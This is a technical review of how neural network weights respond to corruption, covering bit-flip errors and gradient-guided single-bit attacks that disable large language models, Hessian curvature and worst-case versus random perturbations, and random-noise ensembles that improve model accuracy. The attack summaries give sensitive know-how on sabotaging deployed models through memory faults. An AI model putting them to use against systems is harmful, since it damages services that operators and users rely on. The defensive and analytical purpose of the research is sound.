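A memory error changes one weight and leaves the rest untouched. The size of the change depends on which bit flipped and on the number format, so neither absolute nor relative noise describes it well.

An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number q between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale Δ, which is typically the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127. In the usual encoding, with bits b₀ to b₇,

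q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀.

Flipping one bit changes q by between 1 and 128, depending on the bit's position. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by 0.004 and flipping the highest changes it by 0.504. No single flip can change a weight by much more than the largest weight in its group.

Floating-point formats have no such limit. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets its scale, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds its digits. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its value, but flipping the top exponent bit of 0.002 turns it into 6.8 × 10³⁵ (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*). Even in a 16-bit format, one flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768 (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025, *SBFA*).

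An L2 ball can't describe this mixture. A radius large enough to include the exponent flip also includes the corruption that sets every weight to zero, the trivial case the size limit was meant to exclude. A smaller radius excludes the most dangerous flips.

Integer formats allow a fairer comparison between bit errors and ordinary noise, because their changes have a definite average size. If each bit flips with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴ (the bit error rate), about 0.24% of 8-bit weights change, with a root-mean-square change of 52 steps of size Δ. The total length of these changes equals that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 steps on every weight. The second-order mean loss change is also nearly the same, because when the average change is close to zero, it depends only on each weight's average squared change.

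These bit errors concentrate the corruption in fewer weights than normal noise does. The average fourth power of a weight's change is about 2,000 times the square of its average square for the bit errors, compared with 3 times for normal noise. A few large changes make up most of the bit errors' length, and the loss depends on which weights they hit.

### Rare failures among random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested random bit flips on OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters. They stored the weights of its linear layers as 8-bit integers, flipped each bit with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, and repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. Going by the size of those layers, each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. Most trials left the model's perplexity close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

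They then narrowed down the flipped bits in representative failed trials until they found single flips that could reproduce the collapse. The responsible weights all multiplied the same input channel, number 706, in an early layer. Its values reach about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight changes the layer's output by the error times the input, so the same error can change the output about 30 times as much there as in a neighboring channel.

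If a single bit caused each of the 26 failures, roughly 180 such bits out of nearly 700 million would be enough to explain the failure rate. Most of the model's bits could therefore be harmless individually, while a few could each make the model fail.

Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same error rate:

| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
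|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

These models usually survived millions of random errors, which fits the view that random corruption is mild. But the failure rates differ by a factor of 34 between two models of the same nominal size, so parameter count doesn't predict them. A tester running 20 trials on Qwen2.5-7B would have about an even chance of seeing no failures.

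The proposed defense gives the clearest evidence that L2 quantities do not detect this kind of weakness. Liu and Chen multiply each layer's inputs by a rotation and its weights by the inverse, which spreads the large channel over many channels and leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, it does not change the gradient norm, the Hessian's trace and eigenvalues, or the distribution of loss changes from random corruptions on the sphere. Yet with the rotation, none of the four models failed in 1,000 trials, and the worst perplexity was 15.5.

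The improvement is statistically clear only for Qwen2.5-7B, because the other models failed only once or twice without the defense. Part of it may come from a change in Δ, since Liu and Chen quantize the weights again after rotating them. By contrast, rescaling a ReLU network changes the trace and the gradient norm, but if each layer has its own Δ, the stored integers stay the same and every bit flip does exactly as much damage as before.

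Failures are rare only if the error rate is low enough. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on embedding an error-correcting code in a network's weights, tested language models at error rates up to 8%. Every unprotected model collapsed at every nonzero rate tested, but Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B kept the same perplexity to two decimal places at 8% when protected by the code. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk from random flips by correcting errors, whatever the shape of the loss.

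### One chosen bit

An attacker can look for damaging flips instead of relying on chance. In Liu and Chen's experiments, a gradient-guided attack pushed each of eight undefended models past a perplexity of 100 with 2 to 18 flips. Four of those models had usually survived around a million or more random flips.

Guo and colleagues needed to flip only one bit in each of seven language models to lower its accuracy to zero on a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, stored in a 16-bit floating-point format, and scored between 53% and 77% before the attack. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. When the attack could change only 8-bit integer weights, one flip was enough for six of the models, and Gemma3-12B required five.

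Guo and colleagues accepted only flips that kept the changed weight between the smallest and largest original weights in its layer, so the damage did not come from enormous values. A check for abnormal weights would miss such a change, and the change's L2 length is no greater than the layer's normal range. This result supports gradient-based testing, because a small corruption with a well-chosen target disabled a model that random errors rarely harm.

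Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, show that the result depends heavily on the model and on how the attacker chooses the bit. They took five published selection methods, tested the top 64 bits from each, and flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit weights. This gave 320 tests per model:

| Model | Accuracy before | Tests that at least halved accuracy | Tests with perplexity of 1,000 or more |
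|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 120 | 58 |

The accuracy column understates how vulnerable Llama-2-7B is. Guessing on this test scores 25%, only 47% below the model's starting accuracy, so even a model reduced to guessing would not count as having lost half its accuracy. Llama's perplexity shows that many of the chosen bits did severe damage. Gemma-2-2B really was more resistant, and only one of the five methods found bits that seriously harmed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in unusually large activations may explain this, which would fit the behavior of channel 706, but they did not test it.

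Wang and colleagues also flipped the same bit positions in models that answer questions about images and use these language models as components. All 64 positions from the most damaging method on Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of three such models, even though these models' weights can differ from the original's. An attacker could therefore find a dangerous bit in a public model and use it against a related one without computing the second model's gradient. They did not include randomly chosen bits, so their counts cannot be used to estimate how common dangerous bits are.

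### Training against bit errors

If sharp curvature makes networks vulnerable to bit errors, flattening the loss during training should help. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first released as a 2025 preprint) adds a penalty on the estimated trace of the Hessian to the training loss. Networks trained this way had 20–50% fewer bits that destroy 90–100% of accuracy when flipped individually.

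In the preprint, the new training method lowered the share of weights with at least one dangerous bit from 40.1% to 33.6% in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A bit counted as dangerous if flipping it reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. An attacker needed 29 bit flips to reduce a ResNet-50 trained this way to the accuracy of guessing, compared with 11 without the method. The method took about ten times as much computation for the CIFAR-10 networks, but 18% more for the ImageNet models when it penalized only their last layers.

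These floating-point networks are also much easier to break by accident than the integer language models. If 40% of the weights have at least one harmful bit among 32, then on average at least one in 80 random flips is harmful, and a tester could expect to find a serious failure within 80 trials.

Pranto and colleagues conclude that existing methods for finding flat minima do not protect against bit errors. In their smallest network, which has 21,840 weights, the share of weights with a dangerous bit was 48.3% after ordinary training, 48.6% after SAM and 47.0% after HERO, a method designed for small, bounded corruptions. Their own method reduced the share to 38.8%.

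This comparison is weaker evidence against flatness than it seems. In the reported measurements, SAM did not flatten the loss of that type of network. The average trace was 124 with ordinary training and 134 with SAM, and it varied by more than 60 in both cases. The experiment shows that this use of SAM did not help, but not that a flatter network would have been just as fragile. It is also unclear why a smaller trace would protect a network from a weight of 10³⁵, since the second-order expansion does not apply to a change that large.

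### Where concentration fails

The estimate of e^5000 trials assumed that every direction was equally likely, but bit errors are more likely to lie along the directions of individual weights. When a corruption changes only one weight, its alignment with the gradient is that weight's absolute slope divided by G. The squared slopes add up to G², so at most 100 of the million weights can have an alignment of 0.1 or more. A randomly chosen weight has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being one of them. If the gradient is spread equally over 100 weights and is zero elsewhere, finding one of those weights takes about 10,000 trials on average, or 20,000 if the change must also have the right sign.

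The average squared alignment is 1/k for these one-weight corruptions, as it is on the sphere, but the bound on large alignments no longer holds. On the sphere, the probability of an alignment as large as t falls exponentially with kt², whereas for a single random weight it can be as high as 1/(kt²).

Curvature behaves in the same way. Suppose the 100 directions of curvature 10 in the example are individual weights, and the corruption has length 0.5. A random corruption on the sphere raises the loss through curvature by an average of 0.000125, and nearly every draw is close to that average. Changing one random weight by 0.5 has the same average effect, but the curvature adds 1.25 in one draw out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest. The formula for the mean is correct in both cases, but it describes a typical draw only on the sphere.

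Independent errors in many weights can still average out if no single weight has much influence on the loss. Channel 706 violated this condition in OPT-125M, and spreading its influence over many channels is one way to restore the condition. For large floating-point flips, the Taylor expansion also fails, so the estimates based on G and tr(H) fail too.

Despite all of this, a chosen corruption still does more damage than a random one, as the one-bit attacks show. But a few random trials are not enough to predict how a network will behave when faults are rare and large. At a failure rate of 0.1%, which Liu and Chen observed for Llama-2-7B, it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An operator running 10,000 copies under those conditions should expect about ten to fail, even if a hundred test runs found no failures.

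## Does the gap survive where the gradient is zero?

The first-order argument compares a gain of εG along the gradient with a typical random effect of εG/√k. Both vanish when the gradient norm G is zero, and Sun and colleagues' worst-case bound guarantees nothing at an exact minimum. Training pushes G towards zero, so this argument alone may not explain the gap in well-trained networks. But curvature also makes the loss change more in the worst direction than in a random one, and it can do so by a larger factor than slope does.

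### Gradients that training leaves behind

Training rarely ends at an exact minimum of the loss. Engineers often stop early, once performance on held-out examples no longer improves. Many training methods also penalize large weights. At the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so the gradient of the loss alone is not zero.

When the average gradient over the training set is zero, individual examples and batches still have gradients, which cancel in the average. There is no reason to expect the gradients of held-out examples to cancel too. Perfect training would therefore not have removed the ImageNet gradient that Sun and colleagues computed on validation images, though it could have removed their CIFAR-10 gradient, which they computed on training images.

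Large language models are probably not at a minimum for most text. Granziol and Juarev roughly estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026). On Wikipedia text, they found very large negative eigenvalues, which can't occur at a minimum. This doesn't prove that the gradient is large, because a saddle point also has negative eigenvalues and its gradient is zero.

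### The worst case from curvature alone

Now suppose that G is exactly zero and that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Let sᵢ be the share of a corruption's squared length that lies along the i-th eigenvector. The shares add up to one, and the second-order loss change is

L(w + a) − L(w) ≈ ½ε²(s₁λ₁ + … + sₖλₖ).

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't exceed the top eigenvalue, λmax, and equals it when the corruption lies along the top eigenvector. The worst case is therefore ½ε²λmax. For a random corruption, each share averages 1/k, which gives the familiar mean of ε²tr(H)/(2k). Dividing the worst case by the mean gives

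kλmax/tr(H) = k/r.

Here r = tr(H)/λmax is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the curvature. In the million-parameter example, with a trace of 1,000 and a radius of 0.1, everything depends on how many directions share that trace:

| Directions sharing the curvature equally | λmax | Worst case | Random mean | Ratio k/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 1 |
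| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.000005 | 1,000,000 |

Where the gradient is zero, the gap disappears only if the loss curves equally in every direction. If the loss curves equally in r of k directions and is flat in the rest, the gap is a factor of k/r. With a million parameters and 100 curved directions, that is 10,000, ten times the first-order gap of √k. The gap from curvature is larger than the gap from slope whenever r is below √k.

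Shrinking the gradient can therefore widen the gap. Suppose 100 directions have curvature 10 and the gradient lies in their span. As G falls from 1 to zero, the worst-case loss change falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the typical random one falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005. The ratio between them rises from about 1,500 to 10,000.

Random search also works less well where the gradient is zero. To change the loss by a tenth of the worst-case amount, a corruption must have a tenth of its squared length in the 100 curved directions, which is a thousand times the average. A single draw has a chance of about e^(−52,000) of doing so. Summing many draws, each weighted by its loss change, recovered the slope with little computation, but it fails here because a and −a now change the loss by the same amount, so their weighted contributions cancel.

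A tester who can compute gradients can take a small random step a away from the minimum and compute the gradient there, which is approximately Ha. Multiplying by H scales each part of the step by the curvature in that direction and removes the parts with no curvature. In the example, the result lies entirely within the 100 sharp directions, so one extra gradient is enough to find a worst-case corruption. If the eigenvalues are less uniform, the tester can multiply by H repeatedly until the top eigenvector dominates.

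### When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues

The assumption of no negative eigenvalues is reasonable for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. *TPV* (2025) writes the Hessian of a squared loss as the sum of two parts. One is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is built from the slopes of the network's outputs and never has negative eigenvalues. The other is proportional to the network's errors, so it is small for such a network.

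A perfect fit guarantees a gap if the network has enough parameters, because each training example then contributes at most one curved direction per output. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten categories. If the network fitted every image exactly under a squared loss, the number of curved directions, r, would be at most 500,000, so the worst-case increase in loss would be at least 22 times the mean increase from random corruption.

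Language models can't fit text perfectly, because the next word is often uncertain, so their Hessians can have substantial negative eigenvalues. The worst case is still ½ε²λmax, but positive and negative curvature cancel in the trace, so r can no longer be read as a count. If the example had 100 directions of curvature 10 and another 100 of curvature −10, the trace would be zero and k/r infinite. It is better to compare the worst case with the spread of random loss changes, which would be 0.000001. The worst case would be 50,000 times as large.

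### Estimating the effective rank from a radius

Both loss changes grow with the square of the corruption's length, so a random corruption must be √(k/r) times as long as the worst one to raise the loss by the same amount on average. In the example with 100 curved directions, it must be 100 times as long.

We can use √(k/r) to roughly estimate r for a real network. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Li, Tao and colleagues, random corruption needed about 100 times the radius of gradient-based corruption. Setting √(k/r) to 100, with k equal to 11 million parameters, gives an r of about 1,100. The same calculation for ResNet-34, where the ratio was about 230, gives an r of about 400.

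These are order-of-magnitude figures at best. Squaring the ratio turns a factor-of-two error into a factor of four. The gradient was not zero in either comparison, so the slope caused some of the damage, which makes the estimate of r too low. The gradient also wasn't exactly the worst direction, which makes the estimate too high. The random corruptions were large enough that the second-order expansion may not hold.

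### Measured spectra

Researchers can measure the spectrum more directly with the Lanczos method, which never stores H. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by H, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m multiplications, this produces an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues each represent a group of H's eigenvalues. Because a random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along every eigenvector, the method can also estimate how many eigenvalues are in each group.

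*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks exactly in 2016, and that later studies applied the Lanczos method to image classifiers. Those studies found a large bulk of eigenvalues and a few outliers, roughly one per category. If r really is about 1,100 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten outliers account for less than 1% of the trace, since none exceeds λmax. Almost all of the average damage from random corruption would then come from the bulk.

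Meterez and colleagues made a much more detailed measurement on a language model with 168 million parameters. They used 1,200 multiplications, enough to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors. For models trained with small and medium batches, the spectrum had a head of about 8,000 large eigenvalues, which is one direction in 20,000 and close to the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token.

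After the head, the eigenvalues fell off as a power of their rank i, with the largest ranked first. The exponent was about −0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and −0.65 for the full Hessian. If these power laws held for the whole spectrum, r would be about 29 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 2,200 for the full Hessian. The ratio k/r would then be about 6 million and 78,000, respectively, both above √k, which is 13,000. This calculation is only illustrative, because the fits exclude the head and because Meterez and colleagues rescaled the parameters layer by layer before measuring, so their lengths are not plain L2 lengths.

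Spectra for larger models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) reached 70 billion parameters but was limited to about ten multiplications because rounding errors produced spurious duplicate eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev also used ten for the 120-billion-parameter model. They approximated each product Hv by taking the gradient at two points on either side of the trained parameters and dividing the difference by the distance between the points. For a 160-million-parameter model, steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 gave clear outliers. With steps ten times smaller or larger than that range, the outliers no longer stood apart.

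The measured curvature also depends on how much data is sampled. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), cutting the sample from 1% of the training data to 0.01% raised the top eigenvalue and added negative curvature. A small sample can therefore exaggerate the worst case. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, so their sample was probably large enough.

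Granziol and Juarev also tested whether a model's layers can be treated separately. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, they multiplied random vectors by H with and without the curvature terms that link different layers. Leaving out these terms caused an average error of 94% in the products. The terms don't affect the mean loss change from random corruption, but they can affect the worst case, so searching one layer at a time may miss a corruption that spans several.

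### Curvature changes during training

A single measured spectrum doesn't settle r for all of training, because the top eigenvalues change. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters and found that the top eigenvalues fell sharply early on. By contrast, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes λmax rising steadily under constant learning rates, then oscillating around a threshold.

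Zhou and colleagues also plotted the loss along a random direction. The curve widened during early training, and late in training it was wider for models trained with small batches than with large ones. They treat these plots as showing sharpness, but in high dimensions the curvature along a random direction is close to tr(H)/k and gives almost no information about λmax. The early plots show that the average curvature fell along with the top eigenvalues, but not whether the ratio between them changed.

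### Where a small gradient points

Close to a minimum w*, the gradient is approximately H(w − w*). Multiplying by H scales each component of the displacement by the curvature in that direction, so even a small gradient tends to point towards sharp directions. In the two-parameter example, the loss is 5w₁² + 0.05w₂², the minimum is at zero, and training stopped at (0.1, 1). The displacement is about 84 degrees from the steep axis, while the gradient, (1, 0.1), is only about 6 degrees from it.

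Training can remove this advantage. A gradient-descent step with learning rate γ multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − γλ, so the displacement shrinks fastest along the sharp directions. With γ = 0.05, twenty more steps in the example leave the parameters at about (0.0000001, 0.90), where the gradient points almost exactly along the flat axis. A gradient-based corruption of length 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.0095, less than the average of 0.025 for a random corruption of the same length and far below the worst case of 0.05.

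Wen, Ma and Li prove that this problem is a general one. They consider three kinds of sharpness and work out what each becomes near a minimum as the radius shrinks:

| Kind of sharpness | Corruption | Loss change divided by ε² | Two-parameter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction | The most harmful one | λmax/2 | 5 |
| Ascent-direction | Along the gradient | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue/2 | 0.05 |
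| Average-direction | Random | tr(H)/(2k) | 2.525 |

The worst-direction value divided by the average-direction value is again k/r. The ascent-direction value is harder to define because the gradient has no direction at the minimum. Wen, Ma and Li use the lowest value at points arbitrarily close to the minimum, so a tester will usually find more curvature along the gradient than their value suggests. Even this lowest value is above zero, because the gradient near a minimum avoids directions with no curvature. If the network has many such directions, most of a random corruption's length lies along them and barely changes the loss.

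In real training, the gradient can also stay in sharp directions. When the learning rate γ is close to 2/λmax, the factor 1 − γλmax is close to −1, so the displacement along the top eigenvector flips sign at each step instead of dying out. Meterez and colleagues found that most of their training runs stayed within a factor of two of the point of instability, which was set by the learning rate for large batches and by gradient noise for small ones.

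They also measured how the gradient was spread over the eigenvectors at the end of training, in coordinates rescaled to match Adam. In the tail of the Gauss–Newton spectrum, their exponents imply that the squared gradient per direction falls about 13-fold for every tenfold increase in rank. The squared displacement from the local minimum rises about sixfold for the same increase. Training had therefore left this model displaced mainly along flat directions, as in the two-parameter example, but its gradient was still larger along sharp directions because the displacement is multiplied by the curvature.

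SAM, the training method that penalizes sharpness, goes further and turns the gradient towards the top eigenvector. For a quadratic loss and an uphill step of length ρ, each SAM update multiplies the displacement along eigenvector i by

1 − γλᵢ − γρλᵢ²/G.

As G shrinks, the last term grows and the updates start to overshoot, most strongly in the sharpest direction. They settle where each update multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector by exactly −1. The factors for the other curved directions are between −1 and 1, so those displacements shrink to zero and only the one along the top eigenvector remains. Wen, Ma and Li prove that, for a more general loss, the gradient also ends up within an angle of order ρ of the top eigenvector. The result depends on SAM's update rule, so it doesn't extend to networks trained in other ways.

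### One example at a time

The gap is largest when each corruption has to harm only one example. If a network has a single output and fits every training example exactly, each example curves the loss in only one direction, as in the toy loss with two examples, so r is 1 and the worst case is k times the random mean. Wen, Ma and Li show that, in the limit of small corruptions, the factor is still exactly k when each example gets its own worst corruption and the results are averaged.

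However, a corruption tailored to one example may do little harm to the rest. This matters for SAM, which normally computes its corruption on the same batch of images as its update. When Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025), in *VASSO*, computed the corruption on a different random batch of the same size, almost all of SAM's improvement in accuracy disappeared. Using a smaller batch for the corruption made the result worse still. To first order, a corruption based on one batch lowers the loss on another if the two batches' gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

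The cause is noise in the batch gradients. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Li, Zhang and Giannakis found a signal-to-noise ratio between 0.01 and 0.1, so the part of a batch gradient that reflects the whole dataset is much smaller than the part specific to that batch. When they simulated similar noise in three dimensions, the resulting directions were spread almost evenly over the sphere.

The three-dimensional picture makes batch gradients look too much like random corruption. If the ratio compares lengths, a batch gradient's alignment with the full gradient is about 0.01 to 0.1 in any number of dimensions. (If it compares squared lengths, the alignment is higher.) In three dimensions, an alignment that small is hard to distinguish from chance. But with 11 million parameters, a typical random direction has an alignment of only 0.0003, and the best of a billion random directions reaches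 about 0.002. A single noisy batch therefore gives a much better direction than a billion random tries, and averaging more batches brings it closer to the full gradient.

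## Why random changes sometimes improve large language models

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to every weight of pretrained language models and found many noisy copies that beat the original on particular tasks. For their largest model, most copies did at least as well as the original. These results seem to contradict the claim that moving the weights in a random direction barely changes what a network does.

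### Thousands of noisy copies

Gan and Isola mapped the region around the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by adding noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight. They tested 500 noisy copies of each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share that gained at least five percentage points also grew with model size. The copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others.

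They then built a training method, RandOpt, on this finding. It draws 5,000 copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on every new question. Some of the reported accuracies, in percent, are:

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Task | Original, one answer | Original, majority vote | Vote of 50 selected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 39.9 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
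| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 10.8 | 25.6 | 63.6 |

The method needs a pretrained model and achieved almost nothing on untrained networks. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that learns to continue curves. Noise produced useful variety only after the network had trained on several kinds of curve. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so noise had little to improve.

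A 60% share is less surprising than it sounds, because ties count as matches and small corruptions, as in the million-parameter example, help almost as often as they hurt. We still need to explain why such strong noise does so little harm and why some copies gain several points.

The trend with model size also partly reflects differences in noise tolerance. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that smaller models tolerate less noise per weight, but σ was 0.005 for every model size. With the weaker noise in RandOpt, even the half-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on GSM8K. The smallest model's 0% therefore reflects its tolerance to noise at least as much as a lack of better copies nearby.

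### How far the copies are from the original

Noise of 0.005 per weight has a total length σ√k of about 110 for the half-billion-parameter model and about 890 for the 32-billion-parameter model. RandOpt's noise has a length of 55 to 164 for a three-billion-parameter model. All of these lengths are far larger than the radius of 0.1 in the million-parameter example.

The worst-case bound by Sun and colleagues would guarantee a ratio below 2 at a length of 890 only if the gradient norm were at least about 445 times the largest curvature. So the copies are probably far outside the region where the theorem gives a useful bound, and their behavior can't contradict it.

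The geometric argument doesn't depend on the radius. It implies only that random draws almost never come close to the steepest direction, which is a narrower claim than the one these results seem to refute. A copy can improve without coming close to that direction, as long as a small part of its movement is useful and the rest is harmless.

### What the best of N copies gains

Let g now be the gradient of the loss on one task, with length G. It need not be zero even if the gradient of the pretraining loss is, because the slopes of different tasks can cancel in the average. As before, noise of σ per weight gives the first-order loss change a standard deviation of σG. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, use this to show that the best of N copies lowers the loss by about

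σG√(2 ln N).

This is the earlier formula for the best of N trials, εG√(2 ln N/k), with σ√k in place of ε. The number of parameters cancels because the best alignment shrinks as 1/√k while the length of the noise grows as √k. More draws do no extra damage to an unrelated task whose gradient is perpendicular to g, because choosing the copy that is best along g leaves its movement along the other gradient as random as before, with an average of zero.

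With σ = 0.0001 and G = 1, the best of 1,000 copies in the million-parameter example lowers the loss by about 0.00037. A step of the same total length directly against the gradient would, to first order, lower it by 0.1, about 270 times as much. For a model with seven billion parameters and σ = 0.002, the best of 1,000 copies is about 167 away from the original, but its first-order gain equals that of a gradient step only 0.0074 long, so almost all of the movement does nothing to lower the loss. Random search can still improve pretrained models because long random corruptions do them little harm. In a network without that tolerance, the harm from the extra movement would outweigh the gain.

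The formula holds only while slope matters more than curvature. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko checked this by measuring the loss at both w + a and w − a. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, slope dominated at σ of about 0.0001, and curvature mattered more at larger values. RandOpt uses a σ 10 to 30 times as large as 0.0001.

At σ = 0.0001, selection and voting raised held-out accuracy by about 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The same procedure did not help on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions where curvature outweighed slope at every scale. Single copies gained less than ensembles: across 14 combinations of model and task, the best selected copy gained at most 4.7 points on held-out questions, and in six it gained nothing. First-order slope can therefore explain modest improvements from random search, but not gains of 50 points at much stronger noise.

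### Why accuracy can jump when the loss barely moves

Noise can change a language model's accuracy while barely changing its loss. The model usually answers a test question by choosing the most probable token at each step. Suppose that at one step the token leading to the right answer has probability 0.499 and a token leading to a wrong one has 0.501. If noise swaps these probabilities, the loss at that step falls by 0.004, or by 0.00002 when averaged over an answer of 200 tokens. But the model now chooses the token leading to the right answer, so its answer can change from wrong to right.

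The concentration result for a curved loss assumed a limit on how much the loss can change per unit of distance. Accuracy with this kind of decoding has no such limit, because it jumps wherever two tokens are tied. A model with many near-ties can therefore give quite different answers after a change that hardly affects its loss. Most such changes don't systematically favor the right answer, but a test that scores many copies will pick out the copies whose answers happened to improve.

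Formatting makes large jumps even easier. If a test accepts only answers that follow a particular marker, a model that solves the problem but omits the marker gets no credit. Gan and Isola compared Qwen2.5-3B's answers on GSM8K before and after RandOpt. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model found the right answer but formatted it incorrectly, and the ensemble fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the original model's answer was wrong and the ensemble's was right, and 0.7% went from right to wrong.

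These shares imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict format check. It scored 79.8% in the paper's main results, so the split probably overstates how much of the main gain came from formatting. The 12.3% also includes whatever voting contributed, so it doesn't show that any one copy reasons better.

### Luck, voting and the selected copies

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the large gains and examined where they came from. On Countdown, the best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new ones.

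Luck would produce a drop of this size. If every copy had a true accuracy of 67%, their scores on 200 questions would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. The best of a few thousand copies would then score 11 or 12 points above average, even though its true accuracy was the same as the others'.

On average, the selected copies were barely more accurate than the unselected ones. On 200 held-out questions, the original model scored 67.7%, unselected copies averaged 69.4% and selected copies averaged 69.7%. But a vote among 50 selected copies scored 90.8% on the full test set, compared with 66.6% for the original.

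Voting can improve accuracy as long as the noise makes the copies give different wrong answers, because the wrong votes are then split among many answers. If 40% of copies answer a question correctly and no more than 10% give any one wrong answer, then out of 50 votes the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong answer gets at most about 5. The right answer almost always wins the vote, even though 60% of the copies are wrong.

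If so, noise from another source should work as well. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues left all the weights unchanged and added a random number to each of these scores. Each "copy" kept its own set of random numbers for every step and every question, so it leaned consistently towards some tokens and away from others. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt. They also tried a vote over 50 ordinary random samples from the original model, with no selection. Using the original study's code and the same number of copies for both kinds of noise, they obtained these accuracies:

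| Model and task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise in the token scores | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, adding noise to the token scores gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of adding noise to the weights. It did better in three and worse in three. On the chemistry task, which asks for the type of a reaction, both methods brought all three Qwen models to exactly 31.9%, the score a model would get by always naming the most common type.

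The last column also weakens the original comparison with voting. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% on Countdown for majority voting with the unmodified OLMo model, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%. The lower baseline made the noisy copies appear to have a skill that the original model lacked. Selection still matters for weak models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary sampling scored well below both selected ensembles because too few of its unfiltered answers were right.

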